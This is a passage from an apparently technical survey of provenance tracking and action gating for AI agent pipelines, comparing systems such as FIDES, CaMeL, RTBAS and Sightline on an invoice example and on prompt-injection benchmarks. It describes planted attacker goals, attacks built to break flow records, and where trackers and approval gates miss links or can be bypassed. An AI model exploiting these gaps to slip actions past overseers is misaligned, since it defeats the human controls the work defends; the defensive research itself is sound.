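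The best evidence on how often this happens comes from data pipelines. DVC, a tool for versioning data and models, keeps a file that lists each stage's command, inputs, parameters and outputs, and reruns a stage only if something on the list has changed. In October 2026, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla collected public projects that use DVC and tested whether these lists were complete (*Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*). They kept 714 pipelines from 3,524 candidates, with 38,083 commits (saved changes). For each commit, they worked out which stages DVC would rerun, and separately analysed the code to find the modules and settings that each stage actually used. They then looked for stages where these had changed but DVC would have kept the old result.

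DVC's rule avoided 83.4% of stage runs. It kept at least one outdated result in 3.3% of commits, and did so at least once in 218 of the 714 pipelines (31%). Incomplete dependency lists were far more common. Of 3,969 stages that start from a Python program, 54% had at least one unlisted dependency on local code, but the unlisted file usually didn't change on its own.

| Rule for rerunning stages | Stage runs needed | Commits with outdated results | The same, counting changes to the software environment |
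|---|---|---|---|
| Listed dependencies only | 16.6% | 3.3% | 13.2% |
| Plus imported code | 18.4% | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| Plus imported code and environment | 26.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Rerun everything after an unlisted change | 54.7% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Deriving the imports automatically removed most of the errors and increased the work by 1.8 percentage points. This is encouraging for a provenance graph, since software can often collect dependencies that people forget to write down.

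Mukhopadhyay and Nalla checked 40 of the flagged commits by hand. The missing dependency was real in 36, and the change plausibly altered the result in 14. They also tried to rerun stages before and after a change. They sampled 40 of the 124 events that met their conditions, but only three completed every run with consistent results. The output changed in one of those three, where someone had added 13 features to a settings file that the stage read but didn't list as a dependency. Most of the other attempts failed because of missing files, missing packages or errors in the code. Three events are too few to estimate how often an outdated result is wrong, so that estimate depends on the manual check.

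One affected pipeline produces property valuations for Cook County, Illinois. In January 2024 its maintainers corrected a line in the script that evaluates the model, but the script wasn't on the list, so DVC would have kept the old evaluation. The analysis found outdated results in 83 of the 264 commits before August 2024, when the maintainers added the scripts to the list, and in none of the next 141.

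A stricter gate doesn't help when a dependency is unlisted. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla built a gate that checks signatures, versions and expiry dates, and it stopped eight of nine manipulations and faults, missing only the unlisted dependency. When they ran real project histories through it, it released all 1,237 commits in which the analysis had found an outdated result.

The 3.3% isn't a forecast for AI agents. Many public DVC projects are coursework or personal experiments, and people write their lists by hand. An agent's host can record reads as they happen, so it would probably catch the imported modules, but it could still miss a cached answer, a shared folder, or a figure an employee pasted into a prompt.

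### Inferring dependence from what agents wrote

Some researchers try to recover missing links by comparing texts or asking a model. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, built NeuroTaint, which examines an agent's log after the run. For each sensitive action, it searches the log for earlier untrusted sources that might have influenced the action. It first checks whether the action contains a unique code that it planted in the source text. If the code is absent, it looks for overlapping strings and similar meanings, comparing the action with the whole source and then with smaller pieces of it.

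When none of these tests finds a link, NeuroTaint checks whether the source steered the agent's decision. It replaces the source with neutral text, such as "No relevant information found", and asks a model whether the agent would still have taken the action. The model also gives a confidence score, but nobody has calibrated it against actual error rates.

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, a benchmark they built with 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, the source is meant to influence the action. They compared NeuroTaint with FIDES, Costa and colleagues' system.

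| | Links found (of 200) | False alarms (of 200) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | 187 | 16 | 0.921 | 0.935 |
| FIDES | 108 | 106 | 0.505 | 0.540 |

Precision is the share of reported links that are real, and recall is the share of real links that the system reports. NeuroTaint's large lead over FIDES probably overstates its advantage. FIDES reported nothing on four of the frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses and looks more like a problem with the set-up than with the method. The two systems scored almost the same on InjecAgent, an existing benchmark of unsafe actions.

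Ten of NeuroTaint's 13 misses were cases where the source's meaning had faded through repeated rewording or storage in memory, and the other three were steered decisions. Most false alarms came from outputs that merely shared a topic with the source or repeated common knowledge. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* notes that similarity measures fail on short outputs, so invoice amounts could be harder still. Because NeuroTaint runs afterwards, it can find an arrow missing from the graph but can't hold the payment.

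*SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) runs before actions take effect. A language model labels the risks in a request, such as access to credentials. Code copies the labels along every delegation, message, rewrite and summary between agents. Irreversible actions wait until the system has checked the whole path from source to action. The copying and the final rules are deterministic, but the labels and the reconstructed context come from a model and can vary between runs.

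Dai and colleagues tested SafeFlow with attacks designed to break its record of source-to-action paths. It recovered 81.6% of the paths when the attack hid the sensitive content, 85.9% when the attack split the task among agents, and 72.5% when it disguised the tool or target, for an average of 80.0%. Attacks succeeded in 22.7% of cases with SafeFlow, compared with 85.9% without a defence.

In their other tests, SafeFlow performed worse when it had less upstream information. In harmful workflows without these attacks, it recovered 63.5% of paths with only local evidence and 89.2% with all upstream evidence. When only three of its seven labels crossed handoffs, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 12.7% to 22.8%. Dai and colleagues also list a missing provenance edge as a failure case, because the final check then can't connect the events.

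Having a model judge only the finished result is worse. DAPLab gave two leading models a tax rule, a database query and the query's results, and asked whether the query had broken the rule. Each setting had ten queries, half of them compliant, and accuracy never exceeded 50%.

### Why inference gives a rate

Xu, Li and colleagues explain why better measurements don't turn inference into proof. They prove that in a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, a small change to an input can affect the output only through attention. If no chain of attention leads from E2 to an answer, a small change to E2 can't affect that answer. But in practice attention is almost never exactly zero, and they prove that an input that receives very little attention can still decide the output, so no cutoff above zero is safe in every case.

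Other measures of influence can miss a dependency when the model is confident. *GIF* (2026) estimates how much a slight change to each part of a prompt shifts the model's next words. Measures of this type contain the factor 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability of the word the model chose. If the model answers "postpone" with a probability of 0.99, the factor is 0.01, and the wrong total appears to have almost no influence even if it determined the answer. Such confidence is common. In one in five outputs of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the chosen word had a probability above 99%.

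Removing an input to see whether the decision changes doesn't work when another input contains the same information. If 8,400 is in both E2 and a forwarded email, deleting only one of them doesn't change the decision, so neither seems to matter. On duplicated content, this test scored 54.0 to 68.8 at telling real links from absent ones, where guessing scores 50 and perfect separation scores 100. NeuroTaint replaces one source at a time, so it probably has the same weakness.

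Sightline instead learns from labelled examples which attention patterns indicate real use, then sets its cutoff to miss at most a chosen share of real links. With the limit at 1%, it missed about 1% and removed 43.9 to 65.6% of the false links that the union rule creates. The limit holds on average, for new calls that resemble the labelled ones. It can't rule out a link from E2 to a particular payment, and it may not hold when a supplier changes its invoice format or an attacker chooses the text.

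Small error rates also add up. If each handoff loses 1% of links independently, five handoffs lose about 4.9%. Real losses are unlikely to be independent, because calls that share a prompt template tend to fail together. One badly handled template could therefore lose the marker every month.

The union rule has no such error rate for model calls, as long as the graph records everything the model read. Inference is therefore safer for adding arrows than for removing them. If NeuroTaint finds a link that the graph lacks, adding it causes at most an unnecessary hold. But if the gate releases the payment because a tracker found no link from E2 to P3, some releases made this way will be wrong, and the record won't show which.

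## Keeping the marker from spreading to everything

The union rule is safe because it passes on every marker that might matter, so it also passes on many that don't. The excess is small in a pipeline with fixed steps, since each step reads only a few inputs, but it grows quickly once an agent runs the job.

### How one marker stops everything

Suppose the company replaces its fixed steps with an agent. One model calls the extraction tool on each invoice, reads the amounts and bank details, issues the payments and writes the report. The purchase-order check rejects E2 right after extraction, so the agent has a marked value in its context before it pays anyone. Under the whole-context rule, every later tool call carries E2's marker, and the gate holds P1, P2, P3 and M. Halting would have had the same result and saved the cost of the model calls. If the agent keeps its memory between runs, the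 gate holds next month's payments too.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* uses the term "label explosion" for the end state in which every item carries every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything. Cai and colleagues built 400 scenarios, and in 140 of them nothing passes from the source to the action. FIDES, which propagates labels conservatively, still reported a link in 94 of those 140.

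Splitting the work among several agents limits the spread, because each has its own context. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) estimated the size of this effect with a simulation that ran no language models. The simulated agents divide up tasks of 20 interdependent tool calls, and any agent that encounters a marker keeps it from then on. The researchers measured the share of calls that introduce a marker or run while the agent carries one.

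With five agents and four marker-introducing calls, routing all messages through a central agent marked about 5 percentage points more calls than an ideal layout, in which each agent talks directly to exactly the agents it needs. A hierarchy of managers added about 4 points and a ring about 3. Letting every agent message every other one matched the ideal, because messages never had to pass through agents that didn't need them. Using more agents also reduced the spread, but the number of links to monitor grows fast, from 10 with 5 fully connected agents to 190 with 20.

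Giving all the marker-introducing calls to the same few agents always beat spreading them at random. This is easier to arrange for markers set by source, because a security team knows in advance that web searches bring in untrusted text, whereas the company doesn't know which invoice the check will reject. Even the ideal layout lost calls to markers, because nothing in the simulation removes them. Layout can reduce over-marking, but an agent that reads a marked value still needs a way to keep the marker off its other work.

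### Hiding marked values from the planner

FIDES keeps marked values away from the planner, the model that chooses the next step. Costa and colleagues describe the procedure as follows.

1. When a tool returns a result, code compares the label of each field with the label of the planner's context.
2. If a field has a more restrictive label, code stores its value in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner sees the other fields as usual.
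3. The planner can pass the name to another tool. Code inserts the value just before the call, and that argument keeps its own label.
4. If the value needs interpreting, the planner can send the variable to a second, "quarantined" model, which has no tools. The answer goes into a new variable that carries the marker.
5. If the planner has to read the value itself, it can open the variable. Its context then takes on the marker.

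In the invoice job, the planner receives the amounts for E1 and E3, 1,200 and 2,000 euros, but only a name in place of the amount for E2. It can still issue all three payments. P1 and P3 go out because neither the decision to pay nor their amounts carry a marker. The gate holds P2 because its amount is marked. The quarantined model writes M from all three amounts, so M is held too. The agent now holds the same two actions as the original pipeline.

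This works only if the value is marked before the planner reads it. The provisional "not yet checked" marker ensures this, since FIDES would hide each amount until its check returned a pass.

Opening a variable can block every later action, so Costa and colleagues add a way for the planner to learn something from a variable without opening it. The planner can ask the quarantined model for a restricted answer, such as a yes/no or a choice from a fixed list. The label then records the type of the answer as well as its source. A policy can accept a marked yes/no where it would refuse marked text, because a single bit leaves an attacker almost no room for instructions.

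That reasoning fails for outputs that a check has rejected. Whether to postpone P3 is also a yes/no question, and the wrong figure in E2 is enough to change the answer. A pipeline that marks failed checks should therefore block actions that depend on a restricted answer, just as it would for the full value.

#### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated environments, plus 36 attacker's goals that the experimenters plant in the data the agent reads. Its markers record an untrusted source, so the attack results are no evidence about misread figures. The completion rates are still useful, because they show how much legitimate work the markers block. With GPT-4o as the model and no attacks, the agents completed these shares of the tasks:

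| Environment | No checks | Union rule and checks | FIDES and checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

In three of the four environments, the union rule reduced the number of tasks the agent completed by at least half, and hiding recovered part of the loss. Travel is the exception. Many travel tasks use tools that the policy permits even after the agent has read untrusted text, so there was little to recover. GPT-4o also handled the variables badly, mixing up their names and making unnecessary calls. In one Slack task, it listed the channels although the user had named the right one, and the list brought a marker into its context.

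With the checks switched off, FIDES completed on average 23.7 percentage points fewer tasks than the plain agent, so the variables themselves make tasks harder for GPT-4o. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, handled them better. With the checks on, switching from GPT-4o to o1 raised FIDES's completion rate in travel from 41% to 68% and its average lead over the union rule from 8 to 16 points.

For the attack tests, Costa and colleagues paired every user task with every planted goal in its environment. Against the plain agent, 152 attacks succeeded. With its checks off, FIDES allowed 21, compared with 20 for an agent that drops unneeded tools at the start of the task. With checks on, no attack succeeded against any of the agents, including the one that follows the union rule. So the gate provides the security, and the hiding lets more work pass through it. The zero counts depend partly on a manual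 review. AgentDojo's own scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES, which the researchers attributed to scoring errors and actions that the policy allows.

The tested version left out the restricted answers because most of the tasks didn't need them. The benefit of restricted answers is therefore inferred from the design and has not been measured.

### Fixing the program in advance

CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) also keeps untrusted results in variables, but gives the planner less freedom. The planner turns the user's request into a program, and code then runs the program and tracks the data in each variable. According to Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), the main difference from FIDES is that CaMeL's plan can't depend on what the tools return during the run, whereas the FIDES planner may open a variable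 and accept the marker.

For the invoice job, the program might be:

```
a1 = extract(invoice1)
a2 = extract(invoice2)
a3 = extract(invoice3)
r  = read_bank_register()
pay(a1, r)
pay(a2, r)
pay(a3, r)
send_report(a1, a2, a3)
```

Each line lists its inputs, so the program contains the same nine arrows as the original provenance graph. A marker on `a2` spreads to the second payment and the report, while P1 and P3 stay unmarked. No model has to judge what was relevant.

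How the program is written can still cause over-marking. *SPA* also checks a plan made in advance, and its rule for loops gives the loop body the label of the whole list. If the planner writes "for each invoice in the list, pay it" and the list as a whole carries E2's marker, all three payments wait. If the planner wrote a separate line for each invoice instead, two of the payments could go ahead.

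A fixed program works poorly when the right steps depend on what the data contains. Suppose an invoice comes with a credit note that the company has to match with last month's payment before paying the invoice. Unless the user mentioned credit notes, the program won't include that step. Costa and colleagues classified the tasks in AgentDojo and found that the right tool calls depend on the data in 5% of workspace tasks, 10% of travel tasks and over 40% of banking and Slack tasks.

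Kolluri and colleagues consider CaMeL and FIDES comparable in scope and guarantees. Citing both systems' own evaluations, they report that such deterministic policies reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%.

### Masking what a step doesn't need

*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) leaves the marked text in the agent's history and sets how much of it the model may read before each step. Each region of the history, such as one message or one field of a tool's result, has a label.

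1. A screener picks out the regions that matter for the next step.
2. Code combines their labels with the union rule. The result is the label of the step.
3. Code masks every region whose label goes beyond that of the step.
4. The model reads the masked history and proposes its next tool call or answer, which takes the step's label.
5. If the policy doesn't allow a call with that label, the system asks the user.

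Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. The first is a language model judge that receives the history with numbered regions and returns the numbers of the regions needed for the next step. The second uses attention. The agent drafts its next message, a small open model measures how strongly the draft attends to each region, and a trained network sorts the regions into relevant and irrelevant. The network classified 81% of its test cases correctly.

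When the invoice agent is about to pay supplier 3, the screener should select E3 and the bank details. Neither has a marker, so the step's label is clear and code masks E2. P3 and P1 both go out. For P2 and M, the screener selects E2, so the marker stays and the gate holds both. When one conversation extracts all the amounts, masking E2 before the model reads the third invoice also keeps E3 from inheriting the marker.

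#### What happens when the screener is wrong

A screener that is right only 81% of the time can still be used to protect a payment if code removes the regions it left out before the model writes its answer. A tracker that only guesses at relevance instead lets the model read everything, then decides which markers to drop.

| Error about E2 | Mask first, then generate | Generate first, then guess |
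|---|---|---|
| Wrongly judged irrelevant | The model never sees the 8,400, so the answer may be incomplete | The answer may contain the 8,400 without a marker |
| Wrongly judged relevant | Unnecessary hold | Unnecessary hold |

With masking, the model reads only material whose label is within the step's label, even if the screener makes mistakes. The guarantee therefore depends on correct labels and correct masking code, whereas with guessing it depends on the guess being right.

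Xu and colleagues planted distinctive values in prompts and kept the 476 cases in which the model had copied the value word for word, so the dependence was certain. Their version of the RTBAS attention screener found only 42 to 77% of these links, depending on the model. Used only for tracking, without masking, it would have lost the marker in the remaining cases. Their own tracker, Sightline, found all 476. In an agent test, it removed about half of the unnecessary labels without letting an attacker's call through. But Sightline doesn't mask anything, so the marker is lost whenever it misses a link.

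Masking has a weakness that matters more for errors of fact than for attacks. If the screener wrongly leaves E2 out of M, the model writes a report on only two invoices. The report carries no marker, so the gate releases it, possibly without a note about the omission. Code outside the model should add that note.

The screener also reads the marked text, so a marked value can influence which regions it masks. The masked value doesn't enter the answer that way, but the answer may change because of what is missing.

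#### Measured results

Zhong and colleagues tested RTBAS on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and skipped every call that would have needed the user's approval. Without attacks, task completion fell by 10% with the judge and 7.4% with the attention screener, compared with no defence. On travel and workspace tasks, the defended agents did better than the undefended one by 5% on average. On Slack tasks, the agent completed only 22% with the judge and 33% with the attention screener. Many Slack tasks require the agent to read an outside website and act on it, so the actions really do depend on the website and no screener should treat them as independent.

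Under attack, RTBAS lost less than 1% of completed tasks with the judge and 3% with the attention screener. It stopped every attack that broke the policy. RTBAS didn't track one workspace attack because it arrived in text the user had written, which carried a trusted label.

These figures can't be used to rank RTBAS against FIDES, because the two teams labelled the data and set the policies differently. On the banking tasks, the price per task rose from 1.5 cents to 2.8 cents with the attention screener and 3.2 cents with the judge. The time per task rose from 4.4 seconds to 8.7 seconds with the attention screener and 9.7 seconds with the judge. Both screeners need an extra model run before each message.

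The screeners were also less exact than the completion rates suggest. On 37 hand-made tasks involving private data, the judge gave a tool call exactly the right labels in 70% of cases and the attention screener did so in 57%, while a baseline that assumed every call leaks everything was right in 56.7%.

### Rerunning a step without the marked input

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, test relevance by leaving inputs out. Their method first runs the model on the prompt *x* and the full set of documents *C*, which gives an answer *y*. It then looks for a less restrictive label and keeps only the documents that this label covers, *C′*. The smaller set is good enough if

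U(y | x, C) − U(y | x, C′) ≤ λ

*U* measures how well the model predicts the answer *y* from the documents. It is the negative of perplexity, a standard measure of how surprising a text is to a model. The tolerance λ is the largest loss the designer accepts. If *C′* passes, the model runs again on *C′* alone, and the system returns the new answer with the less restrictive label.

The second run gives the same protection as masking. If the test wrongly classifies a document as unimportant, the new answer may be worse, but it can't contain anything from that document. Returning the original answer with the new label would mean guessing that the document hadn't influenced it.

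For the invoice agent, the system compares how likely each proposed action is with and without E2. "Pay supplier 3 2,000 euros" is about as likely either way, so the agent can produce P3 again without E2 and send it. The same applies to P1. A report with a total of 11,600 becomes very unlikely without E2, so M keeps its marker, and P2 keeps its marker for the same reason.

The number of runs depends on the kind of marker. With a yes/no marker, there is only one smaller set to try. If the marker lists origins, every combination is a different label, so ten rejected invoices could produce up to 1,024 sets. The search doesn't have to try them all, because once a set proves too small, it skips all of that set's subsets. A company that keeps origins in its provenance graph could still run this test with a yes/no marker, but it would lose some precision.

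Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method with Llama-2, an open model family from 2023. In a synthetic test, each question came with 14 documents, giving 16,384 possible combinations. The method found exactly the right combination for 86% of questions. Asking the model which documents it had used worked for 1.6% of questions with the smaller version and 12.7% with the larger.

News articles were harder. When the retrieval system supplied all the relevant articles, the smaller model got the label right in 75% of cases and removed 57% of the markers it could have removed. In 23% of the cases where it relaxed a label, it wrongly dropped one. Without the second run, those answers would have relied on unreliable articles and carried no marker. In 40 agent conversations, the method gave a less restrictive label than the baseline more than 85% of the time, but the set is small and the researchers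 wrote it themselves.

### Planning to pick up fewer markers

In the systems described so far, the planner doesn't have access to the rules that the gate enforces, so it may open a marked value it doesn't need and have its next five calls blocked. Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia, an agent on top of FIDES that takes these rules into account when it plans. Each tool's description states its policy, and the agent tracks its own label. Before opening a variable, it has to explain why it needs the value and list the calls it intends to make afterwards.

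The agent can also ask a person to endorse the value in a variable before opening it, so that the agent's context stays free of the marker. If an email contains ten tasks, one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals. When the agent only has to show the contents to the user, it opens the variable without asking, since no later action depends on them.

Kolluri and colleagues measure autonomy in two ways. The "human-in-the-loop load" is the total number of approvals the agent needs across all the tasks it completes. TCR@*k* is the share of tasks it completes with at most *k* approvals each, so TCR@0 is the share it completes with none. The comparison includes a basic agent that needs approval for every consequential call and a union-rule agent that asks only when a call breaks the policy.

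| Model and agent | Completed with no approvals | Completed with any number | Total approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, basic | 28.0% | 72.2% | 59.4 |
| GPT-4o, union rule | 38.4% | 72.2% | 39.4 |
| GPT-4o, FIDES | 50.3% | 56.3% | 7.8 |
| GPT-4o, Prudentia | 42.5% | 61.4% | 23.8 |
| GPT-5, basic | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| GPT-5, union rule | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| GPT-5, FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
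| GPT-5, Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

Averaged over five runs of AgentDojo, planning around markers with GPT-5 raised the share of tasks completed without help by almost 16 percentage points over FIDES and cut approvals by more than 80%. With GPT-4o, it made both figures worse. Two smaller reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, gained 9 and 6 points in tasks completed without help. The method seems to require a model that can follow the rules, and current models are stronger than any of these.

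The approval total counts only completed tasks, so failing tasks can lower it. FIDES with GPT-4o totals only 7.8 approvals partly because it failed so many tasks. Failing tasks doesn't improve TCR@*k* in this way.

A second benchmark, WASP, tests agents that use websites. Prudentia needed no approvals there and resisted every attack, while attacks diverted the basic agent in 15 to 61% of cases, depending on the model and site. But the tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, so the agent never had to open a hidden value.

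An invoice agent that plans this way would issue P1 and P3 while E2 is still hidden. It would then ask the accounts payable manager once about E2, when it might otherwise have sought separate approval for P2, M and the budget forecast. It could also send a report on the other two invoices while it waits. If the company's limit for postponing payments applies, P3 depends on E2 and must wait whatever the order of steps, but P1 can still go first.

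The approval counts are based on the assumption that a call that satisfies the policy needs no human review. Kolluri and colleagues limit this assumption to security, since source labels can't catch a model's own mistakes. With verdict markers, the assumption holds only to the extent that the checks catch those mistakes.

### Choosing among the remedies

None of these methods frees P2 or the full version of M, because both use the wrong figure. All of them can free P1 and P3, but they have different requirements.

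| Remedy | Unnecessary markers that remain | If the model misjudges what it needs | Measured cost | Engineering effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding values (FIDES) | On everything planned after the planner opens a marked value | The gate still sees the marker | 1.6 to 4.3 times the union-rule agent's model bill, with GPT-4o | Labels for fields, a policy for each tool, code for variables |
| Fixed program (CaMeL) | On loops and branches that involve a marked value | The gate still sees the marker | Up to 30% of tasks lost, a figure shared with FIDES | A program runner that tracks every variable |
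| Masking (RTBAS) | Where the screener keeps too much | The answer may lack something, but its label is right | About twice the price and time | A screener, labelled regions, code for masking |
| Rerunning (Siddiqui and colleagues) | Where the test keeps too much | The answer may lack something, but its label is right | At least one extra run, and many more with several origins | Access to the probability of a given answer |
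| Guessing (Sightline) | 34 to 56% of the false links | About 1% of real links lose their marker | 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per call | Labelled examples and an open model |
| Planning (Prudentia) | Where the plan opens a marked value too early | The gate still sees the marker | 1.9 to 2.5 times FIDES's model bill, with GPT-4o | New instructions and a planning tool on top of FIDES |

Kolluri and colleagues did not try to reduce the model bills, yet even Prudentia's highest average was 6.3 cents per task, far less than a reviewer's time costs. Setting up the tools may be the larger expense. With Microsoft's experimental gateway, a developer has to describe the structure of each tool's results, write a function that carries labels from the tool's arguments to its results, and write or choose a policy. Existing annotations, such as "read-only" or "destructive", can supply cruder defaults. In Microsoft's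 framework for agents, a developer can hide untrusted values by turning on a configuration setting.

The invoice job has the same steps every month, so a fixed program would free P1 and P3 with the least uncertainty. Hiding is worthwhile when the agent has to choose its own steps and most of what it handles is in separate fields, such as amounts and account numbers. Masking suits long conversations better, where a marked remark may be one of many and the agent can't treat it as one value. Guessing could help decide which held actions a reviewer should look at first, since a wrong guess only wastes time.

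## Holding dependent actions at the gate

P2 and the full version of M still carry E2's marker, so the gate has to hold them. Whether it does depends on where it is placed and how it handles each type of action.

### Where the gate sits

When an agent calls a payment tool, it normally prepares and makes the payment in a single step. The gate separates these two actions. The agent can prepare P2 at any time, but the gate controls whether the request goes to the bank.

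*Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains why the right time to check for errors is just before an agent submits a result. It presents SpecAgent, a system in which a small model drafts an agent's steps and a larger model reviews them. The system can delete an error that exists only in the agent's history, but once a result has been submitted, editing the history can't withdraw it, so a later check is too late. Checking earlier uses effort on steps that the system could still undo.

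The gate also has to be the only way to act. Before agents, the person who approved a change to a company's code usually held the login that carried it out. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent may now hold the login while a person reviews the change elsewhere, so the agent can act without approval. In the paper's design, only a small adapter, the code that makes the outside call, holds the credential. An attacker who takes over the agent can block actions but can't forge an approval or get around the adapter. Many coding agents don't meet this condition, because they run commands in a terminal where they can reach the user's credentials. In the invoice pipeline, only the gate should hold the bank credential.

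A log entry such as "Alice approved" doesn't identify what Alice approved. Before acting, the adapter therefore checks a structured approval record against four conditions:

1. The run passed through the required approval step on the path it actually took.
2. The decision belongs to the policy version and the state of the approval record that the system fixed when the transaction began.
3. The item about to go out is identical to the approved item.
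4. If the system reused an earlier decision or applied an automatic rule, the reuse or rule was valid, and any reuse left a new record.

Fixing the policy at the start makes a decision reproducible, but a gate that uses markers should look up E2's verdict just before releasing P2, because a check may have rejected E2 while P2 was waiting. The gate still can't stop a payment that was sent before the flag was raised.

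Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the design by rebuilding its records from 271,035 traces of code review, translation and writing assistance. They didn't compare it with a working approval system, so the tests show that the design is feasible but don't measure how many mistakes it would prevent.

### PoisonIvy: using data before verifying it

Holding every action and every later step at the gate until all checks finish would be slow. PoisonIvy, a processor design from 2016, avoids most of the waiting by computing on data it has not yet verified.

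*PoisonIvy*, by Lehman, Hilton and Lee, describes a defence against an attacker with physical access to a computer, such as a datacentre operator, who alters the contents of its memory chips. A secure processor detects this by comparing what it reads with stored hashes, which are short fingerprints of the data. In the worst case, one read leads to ten memory transfers. The design lets the processor use the data immediately, provided that nothing affected by it leaves the chip before verification ends.

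1. The memory controller delivers an unverified block and sets a "poison bit" on it.
2. Any instruction that reads a poisoned value poisons its own result. If a poisoned value decides which way the program branches, everything that runs after the branch is poisoned too.
3. Poisoned results can move freely among the registers and caches, but the last cache can't write them out to memory.
4. The controller holds any memory request whose address is poisoned. Input and output operations wait until all the poison has cleared.
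5. When verification succeeds, the controller clears the bits and lets the waiting requests go.

Step 4 covers even requests to read memory, which change nothing, because they can reveal secrets. An attacker can alter the program so that it uses a secret as part of an address, then watch the connection to memory and learn the secret from the request.

In simulations, Lehman and colleagues measured how much each method slowed programs compared with a processor that has no memory protection.

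| Method | Slowdown on 11 memory-intensive programs | Average slowdown on all programs |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for verification before using data | 40% | 4% |
| PoisonIvy | 20% | 1.8% |

Waiting for verification slowed the worst-affected program by 98%. An unsafe version that uses data early and lets the results leave the chip at any time was hardly faster than PoisonIvy. The two differed on only a few programs, and by less than 1%. Nearly all the benefit therefore comes from using data early rather than releasing results early. This suggests that AI pipelines should let steps use an output before its check finishes, but hold anything that depends on it at the gate until then.

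The rule helps less when each step needs something from outside. Without a cache for the verification data, PoisonIvy was 24% slower than the unsafe version on a test program written so that each read supplies the address of the next. It had to hold each new request until it had verified the previous read. An agent that builds each web query from the previous result would lose time in the same way.

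PoisonIvy treats a failed verification as a physical attack and halts the whole system. Its design assumes that every verification will pass, so it can also clear poison in batches, using two bits per location and about 9.5 kilobytes of extra storage in total. Neither halting nor batch clearing suits the invoice pipeline, which has to clear E1 and E3 while E2 stays marked.

### What the gate does with each type of action

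For a marked action, the right response depends on what would be left behind if the suspect output turned out to be wrong.

| Type of action | Example | Response to the marked version | If E2 is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read inside the company | look up supplier 2's past invoices | runs, and the result carries the marker | discard the result |
| Read from an outside service | ask a credit agency about supplier 2 | waits, or runs without the marked details | discard the query |
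| Reversible local change | enter 8,400 in the accounts | runs in a copy | discard the copy |
| Message | send M to its readers | waits in an outbox | delete the draft |
| Irreversible action | pay supplier 2 | waits, and is refused if a reviewer confirms the error | cancel the request |
| Any action whose inputs the graph doesn't record | a payment from an unmonitored script | refused | nothing to undo |

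*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) uses similar categories to protect workflows that may fail halfway. It stages changes that it can postpone, such as local file edits, and holds irreversible actions at an adapter. The agent receives a reply that the action is queued, so it can continue with other work. *Atomix* runs reversible actions, such as a refundable hotel booking, immediately and cancels them if the workflow fails. For a marked booking, waiting is usually better because the booking is already suspect and cancelling it may involve a fee.

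The researchers tested Atomix on 500 emails from workflows that later failed or that the system should have stopped. Atomix sent none of them. A system that undoes actions after a failure sent 400, because it could not unsend an email. All the systems delivered the 500 valid emails in a parallel test. But when the researchers gave Atomix the wrong category for the email tool, it sent 300 of the 500 invalid emails. A gate that reads markers perfectly would fail in the same way if it treated a payment as a reversible local change.

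#### Reads that reveal something

An outside read needs more care than an internal one because the request itself can reveal information, which is also why PoisonIvy holds poisoned addresses. *Ghost Tool Calls* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks about the penalty for ending a lease early. To save time, the agent also searches for eviction law and loan rates in case they are needed. It never uses the results, but the search providers now have a record of its guesses about the user.

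In a test with 30 tasks, a model that saw only the providers' records identified the sensitive topic in 97% of cases when the agent sent early queries and in 44% when it sent none. Limiting early calls to read-only tools left the figure at 97%. Rewriting the queries in general terms lowered it to 53%, and replacing the outside service with a local one lowered it to 42%.

The system in that study can allow a call, rewrite it, use the local substitute, defer the call or block it. It defers or blocks any call that lacks a label. In the invoice pipeline, the query's accuracy may matter more than its secrecy. If the company asks a credit agency whether supplier 2 can handle an 8,400 euro order, the agency receives a false figure, and discarding the answer doesn't correct the agency's records.

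### Gating tools with side effects

Agents already face a version of this decision in speculative tool calling, where they start a tool before they are sure they need it. *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) permits this only if the step has no side effects, a corrected repeat would overwrite the mistake, or the system can undo the step. It never permits an early email or card charge, however much time the agent expects to save.

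The second case is easy to apply too widely. Engineers call an operation idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. *SPECMEM* (Song, Zhao et al., 2026) notes that deleting a file is idempotent, yet deleting the wrong file is still a loss. Payments have a similar problem. If the bank ignores a second payment with the same reference number, the company can't pay an invoice twice. But if the first payment was mistakenly for 8,400 euros, the bank will also ignore the corrected one for 840.

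SPECMEM saves time by drafting an agent's next tool call from the user's past calls. A drafted call may be wrong, so each tool has a flag that records whether it is safe to run early. Calls to unsafe tools wait until the main model confirms them. Song and colleagues compared this gate with two alternatives in a simulation with 14 unsafe tools, such as money transfers, and 7 safe ones. The figures are averages for a stream of 400 calls.

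| When a drafted call runs early | Wrong irreversible actions | Early runs that did no harm |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 124 | 255 |
| If the tool is safe, or the draft closely matches the user's request | 40 | 244 |
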